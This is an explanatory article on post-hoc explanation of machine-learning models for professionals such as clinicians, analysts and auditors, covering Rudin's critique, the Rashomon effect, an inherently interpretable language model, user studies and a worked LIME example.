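# Post-hoc explanation of machine-learning models for human experts

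## Why trained models are explained after the fact

Post-hoc explanation describes a machine-learning model's behaviour after training, in a form that a person can read and use, without changing the model. The people who want these explanations are mostly professionals, such as doctors who receive a risk score along with a scan, analysts who must decide whether a flagged payment is fraud, engineers looking for a fault in a model, and auditors checking someone else's model. Researchers disagree about whether the practice is sound, or whether people who make serious decisions should insist on models that need no separate explanation.

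### What training produces

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as the pixels of an X-ray or the entries on a loan application, and returns an output, such as a probability of disease or of default. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program repeatedly runs the function on examples with known answers, measures how far the outputs are from those answers, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. Training produces a list of numbers that makes the function fit the data, without anyone writing down a rule for recognising a tumour.

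A short list of rules can serve as its own explanation. If a credit model adds two points for each missed payment and subtracts one for each year in the same job, a loan officer can see why an applicant scored five, work out what would lower the score, and object to a rule that seems unfair. A neural network instead passes the input through many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a large set of parameters, applies a nonlinear function, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. A single parameter in the middle of the network has no meaning of its own, because its effect on the output depends on the input and on most of the other parameters, of which a large language model has billions. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that a doctor who looked inside a diagnostic system would find millions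 of weighted parameters and still not understand why it reached its diagnosis.

The designers are hardly better off. Hatherley and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. A model has training opacity when experts cannot say how the training data led to its parameters, and inference opacity when they cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. An expert with a patient or customer waiting mostly cares about inference opacity. The literature often calls such a model a black box, though "opaque model" is plainer. The opposite is an inherently interpretable model, such as the credit score above, which is built so that a person can follow its computation.

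### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation explains one prediction, such as a transaction's high fraud score. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, for instance with a curve showing how predicted risk changes with age across all patients.

Methods also differ in the access they need. Some use only inputs and outputs, querying the model with many varied inputs to infer what drives the results. They work with any type of model, including one on a vendor's server. Others read the model's internals, such as its activations or gradients (how fast the output changes as an input changes). These work only with certain types of model and require the model's files.

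An explanation is faithful to the degree that it is true of the model, and plausible to the degree that it seems right to its reader. It can easily have one quality without the other. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which explanation methods gave reassuring results even for untrained models. Conversely, a faithful explanation of a badly trained network may look absurd to a radiologist, but it reveals a problem the radiologist needs to know about.

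### Why afterwards, and for whom

Often the model already exists, or a hospital has bought it, so it can only be explained after the fact. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that explanations can only be retrofitted to legacy and inaccessible systems. In other cases, which are common with images and sound, nobody has an interpretable model that is equally accurate. And sometimes people are drawn to an opaque model because it predicts better than the experts do, so its parameters may encode a regularity that no expert has noticed and that people would like to extract.

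Experts want different things from the result. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) uses the fraud case as an example, in which the people who must act on a prediction need more than a yes or no. They need the factors behind the flag and the confidence of the prediction. An analyst deciding that case cares about one customer, while a data scientist debugging the same model wants to know whether its errors share a cause. A scientist may have no decision to make and hopes to discover something about the world. An auditor checks whether the model relies on something it should not, such as race, and someone at the bank has to answer to the regulator.

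One explanation rarely serves all these purposes. Paterakis and colleagues describe engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential variables, believing that they have explained the model. The people who receive the list want to know how the prediction would change under some feasible intervention and whether the data source is reliable in all operating conditions, but they can't learn either from a ranking.

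### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case against explaining trained models after the fact. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), she argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones.

The central argument is that if people still need an opaque model, any explanation of it must differ from it on some inputs, because an explanation that matched it on every input would be a readable version of the model and could replace it. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and a judge or doctor deciding a single case cannot tell which group it belongs to.

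A stand-in model can match another model's outputs and still misdescribe how that model computes them. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks this did not follow. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a stand-in model can reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS never does. Other explanations are too vague to be wrong. Rudin shows two heatmaps of the image regions that influenced a classifier, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

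She thinks people accept all this because they believe a model must be opaque to be accurate. She calls that a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful columns. Her main example is a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises the share of misclassified cases plus a penalty for each rule, so it includes a rule only if the rule reduces errors enough to offset the penalty. The list has about the same error rates as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, over half the forms will contain a mistake.

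The COMPAS example is evidence against secrecy more than against complexity. Rudin notes that no standard machine-learning algorithm produced COMPAS, and that its documentation suggests people could understand it well enough if the company published it.

The central argument also falls short of proving the slogan, because it assumes that an explanation replaces the whole model, and many don't. Anyone with access to a model can run it to check the claim "With $1,000 less debt, this application would have succeeded", which can be exactly true while leaving out nearly everything else. Rudin objects to such counterfactual explanations for different reasons. The smallest change that would flip the decision may differ from person to person, and a judge still cannot incorporate facts from outside the database. There is still a practical worry that explanations that do approximate the model usually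 come with no indication of where the approximation fails.

### The Rashomon effect

Rudin uses the Rashomon effect to explain why simple models should perform as well as complicated ones. The effect is that many different functions often fit the same data with about the same minimum error. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term in 2001, taking it from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, which gives four different views of one murder.

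In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), Rudin, Zhong and colleagues trained several types of model to predict loan default, using records that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a contest in 2018. They then scrambled one input at a time and recorded how much each model's loss, its error score, rose. A large rise means that the model relies heavily on that input.

| Model | Test accuracy | Loss increase: external risk estimate | Loss increase: credit inquiries, last six months | Loss increase: share of revolving credit in use |
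|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (many small decision trees added up) | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The models' accuracies differ by less than the spread between test runs, but their reliance figures are very different. A faithful explanation of the boosted trees would list the external risk estimate as the main factor, whereas a faithful explanation of the logistic regression would give it little importance. A single decision tree with seven endpoints also reached about 72% accuracy. The contest asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it, but an interpretable additive model won one of the prizes.

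Rudin welcomes this, because if a great many models do equally well, some of them are probably simple. The formal argument assumes that every complicated function has a simple one within some small distance of it. If the set of good complicated models is packed with as many non-overlapping balls of that radius as will fit, every ball contains a simple function, so the number of simple, accurate models the set must contain grows with its size. Noise makes the set large. When two applicants with identical records can have different outcomes, no function predicts perfectly, extra complexity mostly fits accidents in the data, and a wide range of functions perform equally well.

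The same reasoning shows where the argument no longer applies. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, distinguishes noisy problems from those in which the input determines the answer, such as recognizing a chair in a picture. She writes that very sparse models perform about as well as complicated ones on most noisy tabular datasets. Neural networks, however, dominate vision and language. Her earlier article does describe an interpretable network for images, which classifies a bird by comparing its head or throat with prototypes from the training pictures and is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it extends. Medical scans seem to fall between the two kinds of problem, since they are images but often do not determine the diagnosis.

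Critics of post-hoc explanation also cite the Rashomon effect. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) warns business researchers that an explanation of any one model reflects only one of many admissible accounts of the data. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. A scientist who wants to know what causes default, and who explains only the boosted trees, may mistake an artefact of the choice of model for a cause. The problem is smaller for an auditor who wants to know what the bank's deployed boosted trees do, because the models the bank might have trained instead are irrelevant until it retrains.

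Reading an interpretable model does not show that the world works the way the model does. Software from Rudin and colleagues lists every good sparse decision tree for a dataset, and one such list for the COMPAS data contains 1,365 trees, each of which anyone can read. For learning about causes, Rudin recommends methods that do not depend on a single model.

Even a fixed model can have several possible explanations. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that local explanations are so ambiguous that whoever supplies them can pick the one that suits their interests without anyone being able to detect it. A bank explaining why it refused a loan could do this.

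### The replies

Defenders of post-hoc explanations mostly accept that they are approximations but argue that they can still be useful. Hatherley and colleagues point out that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. They judge an explanation by what it enables the user to do. For example, a doctor who can predict how changing an input would change the output has some understanding of what causes that output, and can better decide how much weight to give it. They add that people rely on human experts even though experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also makes the comparison with human experts, and recommends refining and validating the methods, much as the sciences learned to manage the biases of human observers.

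The comparison with human experts is the weaker part of the argument, for a reason Hatherley and colleagues themselves give in a footnote. A manager says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of budget, but he is really worried about what it would do to his own role. Lack of budget may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but finding the money will not change his mind. An explanation that misstates how a model reached its output can mislead anyone who acts on it in the same way.

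Rudin describes a pneumonia network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which reflected the equipment used, not the state of the patient's lungs. She says an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed the problem, and so concedes a good deal to post-hoc methods as a tool for debugging. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* also cites a study of two public-policy problems in which interpretable models were not necessarily more explainable than opaque ones.

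Still, the replies mostly do not address Rudin's proposal, which is to ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require sellers to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. For decisions based on tables of records, such as credit and bail, the defence of post-hoc explanation gives little or no reason to reject either rule.

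### A language model with explanations built in

Rudin's alternative has been hardest to supply for language. In August 2026, the company Guide Labs published an attempt. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that had an explanatory structure from the start of training.

The team behind Steerling-8B first used an automated pipeline to label about 11 billion passages of text with concepts from a library of more than 33,000, ranging from broad topics to tone. A concept here is a property above the level of individual words that a person would recognise. The team then changed the end of the network. An ordinary language model computes a long vector of activations and turns it directly into a score for each possible next word. Steerling-8B first rebuilds that vector as a sum of three parts: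 contributions from the labelled concepts, contributions from three times as many unlabelled concepts that formed during training, and a remainder. The scores are a linear function of this sum, so each word's score splits exactly into contributions from each concept and from the remainder.

The training task is also different. The program blanks out random words and adjusts the network until it can fill them in well. Because the network was trained on text with blanks, an expert can replace a word with a blank to see how the output changes.

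Madsen and colleagues call an explanation faithful if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the model. The intervention must also leave the model in a state that its training covered. Ordinary training guarantees neither condition. Deleting a word from a standard model's input may put the model in a state that its training did not cover, in which case the output may change because the input is unusual rather than because of the word's role. A researcher may find a concept in the activations even though the model does not use it. A model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer. Madsen and colleagues accept that each post-hoc method can succeed in principle, but they argue that nothing guarantees it. They also cite the Rashomon effect, in which a second training run could produce an equally good model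 with different internals. Their design keeps the library of labelled concepts fixed across runs, though the parameters still vary.

The concept layer seems to reduce performance only modestly, though only one of the comparisons isolates its effect. Madsen and colleagues trained families of smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of compute. They report a small, fixed offset in the curve relating performance to compute, and no penalty that grows with model size. Comparisons with other open models are harder to interpret. The base version of Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, against 48.2% to 67.3% for six models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. After training to follow instructions, it averages 33.6% on six benchmarks, while three of the five models compared with it score above 50%. Some of that gap must come from Steerling-8B's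 smaller amount of training compute, but the figures do not show how much.

The guarantee is also narrower than "inherently interpretable" might suggest. In the instruction-following version, concepts account for 89% of the output scores, but that figure includes both labelled and unlabelled concepts, and each prediction draws on up to 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled ones. The team tried removing the part of the scores that doesn't come from concepts, but even at small scale the model lost so much capability that they kept that part in. A label can also be incomplete. For example, a concept labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender. The exact arithmetic covers only the last step, and how the network gets from the text to its concept activations is as opaque as in any other model of its kind. Madsen and colleagues state that they do not claim to have made the whole model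 understandable.

Their method works best when it is applied from the start of training. It gives weaker guarantees when applied later by fine-tuning, so a hospital or bank that already uses an opaque model must still explain it after the fact or replace it.

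## What experts need from an explanation

A hospital or bank that keeps an opaque model and explains it afterwards still has to decide what kind of explanation to give its staff. Research on how people explain things to one another, together with interviews of doctors and data scientists, points to six requirements for a useful explanation:

1. It is true of the model.
2. It uses terms that the expert has or can learn.
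3. It answers the question the expert asked, which is usually why the model gave this output rather than that one.
4. The expert can check it against evidence.
5. It shows where the model is unreliable.
6. It costs less attention than it saves.

The evidence is better for some of these than for others, and an explanation that does well on one often does badly on another.

### When people need an explanation

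Some models need no explanation, either because their mistakes have minor consequences or because engineers have studied the problem so thoroughly that people trust the system without asking for reasons. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that the need for explanation comes from incompleteness, meaning that the model's objective leaves out some of what people care about. A clinical system might optimise cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will actually take the drugs. A bank might want to lend fairly but have no full definition of fairness. Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position is uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is. They can't calculate the effect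 of something they left out, so a person has to notice the omission by examining what the model does. An explanation helps with this only if it is true of the model (requirement 1) and the expert can compare it with what they know about the task (requirement 4).

*To explain or not to explain?*, a 2022 paper on clinical decision support, reports the objection that many clinicians care more about whether a source of information is trustworthy than about how it produced the information, so a model that has proved accurate in validation should be enough for them. That seems right when validation would have exposed the model's faults, but it can miss them when the test data have the same faults.

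In network security, for example, analysts use models to tell which application produced a stream of encrypted traffic. In *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026), Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues reduced each connection in a widely used benchmark of recorded traffic to its protocol and two port numbers, which computers use to route data to the right program. On average, 87% of these combinations occurred with only one application. A model could therefore score very well by memorising port numbers, without learning how Skype or Netflix traffic behaves, and might then fail on a network with different ports. Many studies also split this kind of data at random, so packets from one connection end up in both the training set and the test set. The test score would not reveal this reliance on port numbers, but an explanation that highlighted them would make it clear to any analyst who knows what a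 port is.

### Why this rather than that

The computer scientist Tim Miller thought his colleagues were designing explanations by intuition. For *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things, and identified four findings.

Explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, which Miller calls the foil. In his example, an entomologist asks why software that identifies arthropods in photographs labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle. The explanation is that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. A different foil requires a different explanation. Bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes in Miller's simplified table of species, so explaining the label "bee" instead of "fly" requires mentioning the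 stinger or the extra wings. A full list of the animal's features would be true in either case, but the entomologist would have to work out which ones mattered.

Explanations are also selected. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and they are used to picking one or two causes from a very large number, though their biases affect the choice. Explanations are social too, because the explainer tries to judge what the listener already believes. Miller's entomologist asks how the software arrived at eight legs, and the software highlights the legs it counted, which lets the entomologist check the claim (requirement 4). The entomologist then asks why it didn't answer "octopus", since an octopus also has eight legs. The software replies that it can only classify arthropods, which is a limit the entomologist needs to know about (requirement 5).

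Miller's remaining finding is that causes matter more than probabilities. People find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying as an explanation unless they also learn what causes it. This is a hazard with models trained on correlations, because an accurate explanation of the model can leave an expert with a false belief about the case. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post from a British research hub on healthcare AI, gives the example of a system that flags a patient as at risk of sepsis and lists low blood pressure as the leading factor. The doctor is tempted to read that as a cause of the illness. Low blood pressure may well have raised the model's score, but it doesn't follow that it is making the patient septic, or that raising it would remove the danger.

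Miller limited his survey mostly to everyday explanations of particular events, so it applies well to a doctor asking about one patient but less well to a scientist or auditor who wants to know how a model behaves in general.

### What clinicians choose

If people want contrasts, clinicians might prefer counterfactual explanations, like the one about a loan applicant with $1,000 less debt. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared counterfactuals with feature attributions and rules. A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. A rule lists conditions that are enough to keep the prediction the same, whatever the values of the other inputs.

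The study used a neural network that predicts whether a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians at two American academic medical centres looked at five synthetic patients, all of whom the model rated as high risk. For each patient they ranked the five most important signs of danger, saw the three explanations in random order, and could change their ranking after each one. They also rated statements about each explanation from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

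| Explanation | "Increased my trust in the prediction" | "Increased my understanding of the model" | "I understood the explanation" | Average changes to the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Counterfactual | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Rule | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Attributions ranked first on every measure, although the differences were small. When participants rated each type of explanation again at the end of the survey, most of the differences were no longer statistically significant.

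This is weaker evidence against Miller than it looks. The attributions already contained a foil, because the method measured each contribution relative to a baseline patient, built from the median values of 100 patients in the training data. They therefore explained why this patient's risk was higher than a typical patient's. Clinicians may also have learned little from the counterfactuals. In one example, the patient would have fallen below the high-risk threshold with a slower heart rate, slower breathing, less added oxygen and higher blood pressure, which most nurses would already recognize as signs of lower risk.

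Nearly half of the participants (18 of 39) wanted to see several types of explanation together. Physicians considered explanations more important after using them, while nurses' views did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that physicians can use an explanation to reason through a diagnosis, whereas nurses more often follow set protocols.

Patients may want different explanations from physicians. A news report, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients responded to clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the patient group reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual ones, perhaps because people who have just received a diagnosis wonder what could have been different.

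### Terms and cognitive fit

In psychology and information-systems research, cognitive fit is the idea that people solve a problem better when the form of the information matches the task. For example, a table is better for looking up yesterday's potassium level, but a line graph is better for seeing whether potassium is rising.

*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes CheXplain, a system for chest X-rays that showed physicians contrasting images. Its designers chose contrasting images because physicians said they commonly decide by comparing normal and abnormal X-rays. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, distinguishes what three readers need from the same result. An endoscopist may need to see where the lesion is and which features point to competing diagnoses. A pathologist may need to trace the output back to the tissue's shape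 and structure, and a patient needs to hear in plain language what the result means and whether it changes the options.

The format of an explanation can affect experts' mental effort and trust even when it has no visible effect on their decisions. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a 2026 experiment, had 22 clinicians diagnose lung diseases with the help of a conversational AI system that presented its explanations in different formats. Decision trees required the least mental effort and flowcharts the most. Highlighted text earned the most trust and was the most popular format, preferred by 36% of participants. The experiment detected no effect of format on diagnostic accuracy, though with 22 participants it could easily have missed one.

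Even people who build models can have trouble with the vocabulary of an explanation, which is a separate problem from its format. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The participants were given charts from SHAP, a popular program that computes feature attributions. One expert saw a value of minus 0.86 and could not tell whether it was a slope. Several others did not understand how SHAP calculated its values and went back to writing their own code.

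The novices treated the charts as the truth about the model, while the experts mostly used them to check hypotheses they already had. The experts' caution did not always help, as several blamed SHAP for odd patterns that came from the data or the model. Only two recognised that SHAP had exposed a fault elsewhere. On a ten-question quiz about the model, novices averaged 81% and experts 74%, a gap too small to mean much with 23 people. All the participants were between 21 and 30, so the experts had good training and some professional experience, but not decades of it.

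Requirement 2 therefore allows terms that the expert can learn. An expert can learn what a SHAP value is if someone explains the calculation. A pattern that the model relies on is harder to learn if the profession has no word for it.

### Evidence, limits and responsibility

Clinicians also want to understand a tool as a whole before they look at any single prediction. In 2019, Cai and colleagues interviewed pathologists about an AI assistant for diagnosing prostate cancer. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) reports that the pathologists wanted to know the assistant's general properties, such as how conservative it was and what data it had been trained on. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to call borderline samples cancer can allow for that tendency, and could do the same with software.

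Later interviews suggest that developers still tend to focus on different information from what clinicians want. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about the information people needed about clinical decision-support systems. The AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do next within their existing routine. The clinicians valued a system when it gave them a new insight that fitted the context. Sixteen people in one country cannot show how common these views are, but the mismatch resembles the one Paterakis and colleagues described between engineers and their readers.

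The Dutch clinicians also left much of the responsibility for trust and accountability to their institutions, but reported having little legal or organisational support when a system was uncertain or wrong. Mansi and Riedl (2025) examine the same worry in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*. They interviewed 10 physicians about where they anticipate errors and what they need from explanations. Physicians feel ethically, professionally and legally responsible for what happens to the patient, and see it as their job to protect the patient from harmful recommendations. They therefore need to know when the model is likely to be wrong (requirement 5), and need evidence to justify overruling or following it (requirement 4).

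LMU München's *Medizinische Diagnosen*, a May 2026 press release, describes an experiment with 101 radiologists. In the release, the radiologist Boj Friedrich Hoppe says that a plausible-sounding answer is not enough, and that doctors must be able to follow which clues support a diagnosis and where the uncertainties lie. The step-by-step explanations in the experiment named image features, which a radiologist can check against the scan, as well as clinical clues and reasons for ruling out other diagnoses.

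Explanations may be more persuasive when they are too vague to check, because they give the reader little to disagree with. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, from MIT IMES, describes a study of skin-disease diagnosis in which people without medical training found a language model's explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

### The cost of attention

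Reading an explanation takes time that an expert could spend on the case. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that someone must understand a bedside decision quickly, while a scientific researcher may be willing to spend hours on one explanation. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, give the example of a stroke, where every minute of delay can harm the patient. A hospital may sensibly choose a faster, narrower explanation over a more complete account of how each region of a brain scan affected the output.

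The value of an explanation also depends on the decision. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a 2026 interview study, a paediatric nurse said a recommendation about which bed to give a patient needs less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia, which staff might confuse with another lung disease. Another nurse thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. Seven participants hoped explanations would help when they had too much to think about, but an explanation can only do this if it is shorter than the reasoning it replaces.

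Most clinicians seem to want brevity. In Brown and colleagues' study, 30 of 39 preferred to see only the few most important inputs with their scores, and 32 of 38 preferred a short list of conditions to the full rule. The expert data scientists whom Naqvi and colleagues observed, however, called simple bar charts too simplistic. They preferred dense plots and tables of counterfactuals because these let them draw their own conclusions. The novices disliked the dense plots and tables. Data scientists looking for faults need to examine the extra detail as part of their job, so a chart that takes more attention to read can still be worth using.

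### Where the requirements conflict

Shortening an explanation often makes it misleading. The model in Brown and colleagues' study used 55 kinds of measurement, recorded repeatedly over time, but the attribution charts showed only five to seven of them. Each score on such a chart may be correct, but a reader could easily assume that the omitted inputs hardly matter, even if their combined effect is large. Designers could state on the chart how much of the prediction it leaves out, though this would give experts one more number to read.

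A more serious conflict arises because experts check explanations against what they already know. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested how this affects trust. They asked 22 doctors and 22 computer-science students to imagine advising an organisation on whether to adopt various image classifiers. One of the classification tasks was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. For each prediction, participants saw a heatmap and a score for how faithful it was to the model. The researchers invented both, drawing heatmaps that covered either the relevant part of the lung or an irrelevant area, and assigning faithfulness scores either very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05.

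Participants answered on a scale from −2 (reject the model) to +2 (recommend it). The table gives the average change in their answers on the X-ray task.

| Change in the explanation | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap moves to the relevant area, high faithfulness | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| Heatmap moves to the relevant area, low faithfulness | +1.11 | 0 |
| Faithfulness rises, heatmap on the relevant area | +0.82 | +0.32 |
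| Faithfulness rises, heatmap on an irrelevant area | +0.11 | +0.09 |

Doctors trusted a model much more when the heatmap agreed with their medical knowledge, even when they could see from the faithfulness score that the heatmap hardly described the model. This is a mistake, because the position of an unfaithful heatmap on the lung is no evidence about how the model works. One doctor wrote that the heatmaps mattered more "than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness scores.

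Han and colleagues have only thin evidence for their other conclusion, that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness. Nothing had much effect on the students' answers about the X-rays. Faithfulness had a significant effect on laypeople only in a different task, where the doctors served as the laypeople and judged pictures of male and female butterflies. The doctors may not have ignored faithfulness on the X-rays. When the heatmap was in the right place, a high faithfulness score raised their trust by 0.82, though the effect was not significant after correction for 36 tests.

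Requirement 2 also helps explain the doctors' behaviour. They had years of practice reading lungs but only a few minutes' introduction to the faithfulness score. Ramachandram and colleagues recommend training users to consider faithfulness before asking whether an explanation agrees with what they know. Training might help, but a hospital could also have someone test explanations for faithfulness beforehand and show doctors only those that pass.

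Agreement with prior knowledge is a reasonable test of a model if the explanation is faithful. It could have caught the pneumonia network that had picked up on the word "portable". The test works less well when the model is right and the expert's knowledge is incomplete, because an expert who accepts only familiar explanations will not learn much from the model. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, seven participants wanted explanations that fitted their own mental model, and a senior neonatal doctor favoured one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Four wanted plausible explanations that could support or challenge their view.

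### Finding out whether an explanation works

An explanation that experts like may not meet the requirements. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians gave the highest ratings to a box around the suspicious area combined with a written report. Yet when the researchers included false diagnoses, half of the participants trusted them. Brown and colleagues' study has a related weakness. It measured whether explanations increased trust, but all its cases were realistic examples of high risk, so it could not show whether the clinicians would have lost trust when the model was wrong.

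Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three levels of evaluation, which differ in how closely the test resembles the real work:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real experts on the real task, or on a shortened version of it. Researchers might measure whether doctors with an explanation catch more errors than doctors without one. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with those of explanations written by people.
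- Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, often with people who are not experts. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or work out how to change an input to get a different output.
- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers calculate a stand-in for quality, such as the number of rules in an explanation, and look for methods that improve it.

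The calculated measures are easy to obtain, but they are only worth improving if experiments with people have already shown that they correspond to something useful. A doctor may find a list of ten rules easier to use than a list of three if the ten follow the order of a normal examination. Tests with laypeople have a similar problem, because someone who can predict a model's outputs on a toy task may not notice a dangerous error on a hospital ward.

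Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and the experts' performance in each cell. Researchers could then look for patterns, such as whether bedside medicine and content moderation need similar explanations because both involve quick decisions about single cases. Every cell would need its own experiment with busy professionals. Brown and colleagues' survey took 48 minutes on average, and only 39 of the 62 people who started it finished. That was still enough to make it one of the largest studies of explanations with clinicians.

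## Explaining a prediction by its inputs and by comparable cases

The clinicians in Brown and colleagues' study saw attributions, counterfactuals and rules as finished charts. Each type of chart comes from a different calculation, and a clinician who misreads one can draw the wrong conclusion about a patient. An invented model with two inputs makes the differences between these calculations easy to check by hand.

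The model predicts the risk that a hospital patient will deteriorate. Input A is 1 if the patient is over 75 and 0 otherwise. Input L is 1 if the patient's blood contains a high level of lactate, a common sign of severe illness, and 0 otherwise. The formula is:

risk = 0.10 + 0.10A + 0.20L + 0.30AL

| Patient | A | L | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or under, normal lactate | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Over 75, normal lactate | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
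| 75 or under, high lactate | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Over 75, high lactate | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

The interaction term, 0.30AL, adds to the risk only when both signs are present. Age alone adds 0.10 and high lactate alone adds 0.20, but together they add 0.60. The patient is over 75 and has high lactate, so the score is 0.70, and the ward's alarm sounds at 0.50 or above. This model is small enough to understand without help, so anyone can check whether an explanation of it is true.

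### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be right near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method. It needs a case and permission to query the model, and it works as follows:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that can be present or absent. For a document these might be words, and for a photograph, patches of similar pixels.
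2. Make many altered copies of the case by removing parts at random, for example by greying out some of the patches.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs, so that copies with larger weights count for more, and allow it only a few non-zero coefficients.

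LIME fits a simple model g by minimising Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², where f is the original model, z is an altered copy of the input and π(z) is that copy's weight. The coefficients of g are the explanation. They show which parts of the input push the score up or down near this case.

The two-input patient has only four possible versions, including the original, so LIME can query them all. Suppose that removing an input means setting it to 0, and that the weights are 1 for the original, ½ for each version with one change and ¼ for the version with two. The best linear fit is then −0.03 + 0.30A + 0.40L. It correctly ranks lactate above age and gives this patient a risk of 0.67, close to the true score of 0.70. But it gives a patient with neither sign an impossible risk of −0.03. The fit is poor there because that version is furthest from the original and so has the smallest weight.

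The coefficients also depend on how quickly the weights fall. They are 0.25 for age and 0.35 for lactate with equal weights, but 0.37 and 0.47 with weights of 1, 1/10 and 1/100. The model is the same in every case, and the data don't determine which weights are right. In practice, LIME also samples the copies at random, so two runs can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook these sources of uncertainty.

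Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling the user how well the linear model fits the copies, a measure that few other explanation methods offer. In the example with weights of 1, ½ and ¼, the linear model accounts for about 93% of the weighted variation in the scores, even though it has no term for the interaction, which is half of the rise from 0.10 to 0.70. The choice of parts can also hide the reason for a prediction. For example, a list of patches can't explain why a model labels every sepia photograph "retro".

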